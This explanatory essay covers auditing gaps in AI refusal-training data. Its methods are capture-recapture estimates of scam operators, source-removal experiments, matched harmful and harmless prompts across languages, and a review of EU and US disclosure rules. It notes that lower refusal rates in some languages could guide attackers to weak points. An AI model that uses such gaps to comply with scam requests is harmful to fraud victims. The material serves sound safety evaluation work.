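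For Swahili, the company has 20 operators, the vendor has 15, and one is on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 300 operators, of whom 266, or 89%, are on neither list. With two operators on both lists, the estimate would have been 150, and with none, the formula would have given no finite answer. The 95% interval runs from about 70 to nearly 12,000. Swahili operators make up just under 10% of the known operators in the two languages but 23% of the estimated total. This suggests that the company is missing a larger share of operators in Swahili, but the figure of 300 is too uncertain to use for planning.

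Errors in matching the lists also affect the estimate. In one study, Ball spent weeks training a model to recognise the same person on four lists, even when one list spelled the name "Perez" and another "Peres", according to Pacific Standard's *All the Dead We Cannot See*. Scam operators are probably harder to match, because they change their names on purpose and may use dozens of accounts. If staff overlooked 10 of the 30 matches, the English estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

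### Dependent lists and invisible cases

Ball and his colleagues at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group use the same approach to estimate conflict deaths. In the Philippines, journalists documented 2,320 drug-linked killings over 18 months. Ball estimated that close to 3,000 people could have died, more than three times the police figure (ICIJ, *Counting the dead*, 2019).

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019) explain in *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* that the two-list formula is usually unrealistic for casualty estimation because of two assumptions. It assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a person's chance of appearing on the other, and that everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list.

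In Guatemala, researchers had one list of killings based on testimony from Catholic communities and another from organisations mostly associated with the political left. People who trusted one project were less likely to talk to the other. The lists therefore overlapped less than they would have by chance, which makes an estimate based on those two lists alone too high. A third list let the researchers measure this dependence and correct for it. The three lists documented more than 54,000 killings, and the researchers estimated a total of about 132,000.

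More often, the same cases are easy for both sources to find, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, found this problem in a US government estimate of killings by police over eight years. The estimate used two lists, with 1,681 killings on both, 1,939 only on one and 1,704 only on the other. One of the lists came from the FBI. For the other, 26 states had looked for cases only in the media, and a killing prominent enough to be in the news was probably also more likely to be on the FBI's list.

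The number of cases on neither list can be written as

$$n_{00} = \theta \, \frac{n_{10} \, n_{01}}{n_{11}}$$

where $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are the cases on only one of the lists and $n_{11}$ are those on both. The number $\theta$ is 1 if the lists are independent and greater than 1 if the same cases tend to appear on both. With $\theta = 1$, the formula gives about 1,970 unrecorded police killings. Two lists can't reveal $\theta$, so Lum and Ball took a range of values from lists of killings in five other countries. They estimated about 10,000 killings in total, roughly half of them on neither list, which implies a $\theta$ of about 2.4. With the same value, the English-language scam operators missing from both lists would number about 1,600 instead of 680.

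The company's two lists would probably also overlap too much. If the vendor's cases help train the company's classifier, the classifier will get better at catching the operators the vendor already finds. The auditor should therefore use lists that the company and the vendor completed before exchanging any cases.

Estimating each group separately helps when sources are more likely to record different kinds of cases. In Peru, non-governmental organisations tended to record victims of the armed forces and miss victims of the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues describe how researchers divided Peru into 59 areas and analysed each separately. An auditor could divide abuse data by language and tactic, but the Swahili lists are already too short for one reliable estimate. Even estimates for whole regions can have wide margins of error. Lum, Price and colleagues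 (2010) estimated 5,832 killings in Casanare, Colombia, between 1998 and 2007, with a 95% interval from 3,822 to 9,332.

No formula can correct for operators that neither source could have found. Suppose there are 500 careless operators and 5,000 careful ones, and each list catches 40% of the careless operators and none of the careful ones. Each list then has 200 names and, if the lists are independent, 80 names appear on both. The formula gives $200 \times 200 / 80 = 500$, which is the correct number of careless operators but leaves out all the careful ones, and the error can't be detected from the lists.

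Manrique-Vallier and colleagues call people with a very small chance of being on any list "practically invisible". They consider it implausible that someone could be killed without anybody noticing, but chatbot misuse can go unnoticed because even the victims often can't tell that a chatbot was involved. An auditor should therefore report the result as an estimate of the number of operators these sources could have found, not of all operators.

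### Testing whether the gaps matter

An archive can lack many kinds of scam without harming the chatbot, if refusals learned from other scams carry over to the missing ones. To test this, the company can repeat the refusal training with one source removed. If the vendor supplied 2,000 of the 12,000 records, the company would train one version of the model on the whole archive, one without the vendor's records, and one without 2,000 records chosen at random. The third version separates the effect of losing a source from the effect of having less data. The experiment on identity terms in HH-RLHF lacked this control.

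The company then tests all three versions on Swahili scams from the traffic sample that it did not use for training. Suppose the harmful compliance rate is 10% with the full archive, 11% without the random records and 24% without the vendor's. The vendor's records reduce compliance by about 13 percentage points more than an equal number of typical records would. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by a few points. If removing the vendor's records makes no difference, they may duplicate what the other sources provide, or the test may lack the kinds of scam that the vendor finds.

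Refusal training is only a late stage of building a model, so repeating it costs far less than starting again. A company could save more by using a small model, but the results might not hold for a large one, since the same data affected the small and large versions of Llama differently in the language-mix experiments.

Removing a source from the training data shows only the effect of scams already collected. To measure the effect of missing scams, the company could add 500 newly collected Swahili scams to one version of the data and 500 new English scams to another.

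The last step is to measure refusals on matched prompts. Native speakers write 400 pairs of requests in each language. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. For example, the harmful request might ask for a message offering a fake loan, and the harmless one for a message warning relatives about such offers. Some pairs should start from local scams instead of translations. Other native speakers then grade the answers.

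Suppose the chatbot complies with 4% of the harmful requests in English and 12% in Swahili. With 400 requests per language, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 4 to 12 points. With 40 per language, it would run from about −4 to 20, so the auditor couldn't tell whether there was a gap. The harmless requests matter just as much, because a model that refused everything in Swahili would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

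A gap between Swahili and English may come from selection, or the model may be worse at Swahili. Selection is the more likely cause if the archive has few Swahili scams and the new Swahili examples narrow the gap more than the new English ones do. If neither set narrows it, the company should investigate the model's general ability in Swahili.

### Oversampling rare harms

Representative data doesn't have to contain every harm in proportion to its frequency. If one abusive request in a million concerns a biological weapon, a proportional archive of 12,000 abusive requests would almost certainly contain none. Developers are right to collect many more of these requests than a random sample would provide, and to spend less on examples of common abuse once more of them stop improving the model.

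The auditor needs to check whether the collectors chose and recorded any imbalance between kinds of harm deliberately, and whether the cases within each kind are varied enough. Suppose 600 of a company's 12,000 abuse records concern weapons, and 590 of those came from English-speaking experts in one red-teaming exercise. The company has oversampled weapons, which may be sensible, but it still has very little data on how anyone else might ask about them.

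Hardly any traffic involves the rarest harms, so the auditor has little to compare with the archive and has to rely on experts to list the plausible attackers, languages and methods. The experts may leave some out.

### Secrecy and access

Publishing the results of an audit could help attackers. If a company announced that its chatbot complied with 12% of scam requests in Swahili, fraudsters would know which language to try. But they could find this out themselves by sending a few dozen requests, while regulators and customers have no comparable way to learn what an archive lacks. The company could fix the worst gaps before publishing the results, just as security researchers often wait for a software flaw to be fixed before they disclose it.

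The company could also publish only totals, such as the number of empty cells without naming them, the number of records in each language, and broad error rates. But if a table gives the total for a language and the counts for five of its six tactics, readers can work out the sixth by subtraction, so the company would have to withhold at least two of the counts.

Outsiders can't tell from totals whether the company sorted its records correctly, so someone independent needs to examine the records themselves. Auditors could work on the company's computers without being able to copy any text, and take away only figures that a second person had checked for confidential details. They should draw their own samples, because a company that chooses which records to show could bias the audit. They could also ask suppliers how many records they delivered. If a supplier delivered 2,000 records and the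 archive contains only 1,400, the auditors should find out why the company discarded the other 600 and whether those were mostly in certain languages.

Some material is illegal to share even under these conditions. Most countries prohibit possessing child sexual abuse images, so only a body with legal authority could examine them. That body could give the auditor counts by source, date and type instead of the images.

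*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, says that a new ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material should not prevent red teaming to check compliance, where national law provides a defence. This provision covers tests of AI systems and doesn't give auditors a general right to exchange archives. The regulation also lets more AI developers process sensitive personal data, such as people's religion or ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor might need such data to compare groups of users.

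### What current rules require

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to train, validate and test AI systems on data that is sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but only if the Act classifies those systems as high-risk. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The 2026 amendment postponed this rule, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary chatbot's refusal training is outside the rule unless someone uses the chatbot as part of a high-risk system.

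Developers also lack official technical standards for measuring representativeness. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covers quality management.

The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU to publish a summary of what they trained each model on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says this covers every stage of training, including alignment, so it includes safety data. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's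 *General FAQ*).

However, a developer can follow the template without revealing anything an auditor needs to know about selection. Developers don't have to give the exact mix of data, and they have to name private datasets from outside suppliers only if their use is already publicly known. A company that buys abuse data from a vendor can therefore describe it in general terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Developers must also give a general description of the languages in the training data as a whole, but not of those in the safety data.

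Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that the Act's summary template has developers report whether they used each type of source but not how much, and that nobody outside the company audits the answers. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. Most of those it graded got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

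California has a similar law, and the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were just as general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also has a rule on whether safeguards work, but it covers only two kinds of harm. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material unless they have adequate safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, and says that safeguards must demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A company whose model refused such requests in English but not in Romanian might struggle to meet that standard. The rule gives companies a reason to fix gaps in their safety data, but it doesn't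 require them to measure or disclose those gaps.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates services such as social networks and search engines, requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and those moderators' linguistic expertise (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). On the standard reporting form, platforms also give accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language, as Maynard explains in a guide to the reports. Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful posts it finds. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026)).

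Recall is particularly useful for detecting selection bias, but only if the platform measures it on a random sample of posts. If the sample contains only posts that its classifier flagged or users reported, recall won't account for violations that both missed. Successful appeals aren't a good substitute, because they depend on who knows how to appeal. In 2019 independent experts advised Facebook to publish precision and recall and not to rely on appeals as its only public measure of accuracy, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

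The Digital Services Act's language requirements leave out many of the people in the earlier examples, because Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish and Swahili aren't official EU languages. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that platforms also don't have to report the language of the posts they moderate. The required figures describe how well moderation works, not what data the platform used to train its classifiers.

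Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in December, in a story also carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the agreement is part of a voluntary accord with the White House, and companies face no penalty for missing the date.

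The auditors are to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They could do this by testing finished models without examining any abuse data. These tests could include matched prompts in many languages, but the auditors would need access to the archives to remove sources or count empty cells. Because the accord is voluntary, that access will probably depend on what each company agrees with its auditor.
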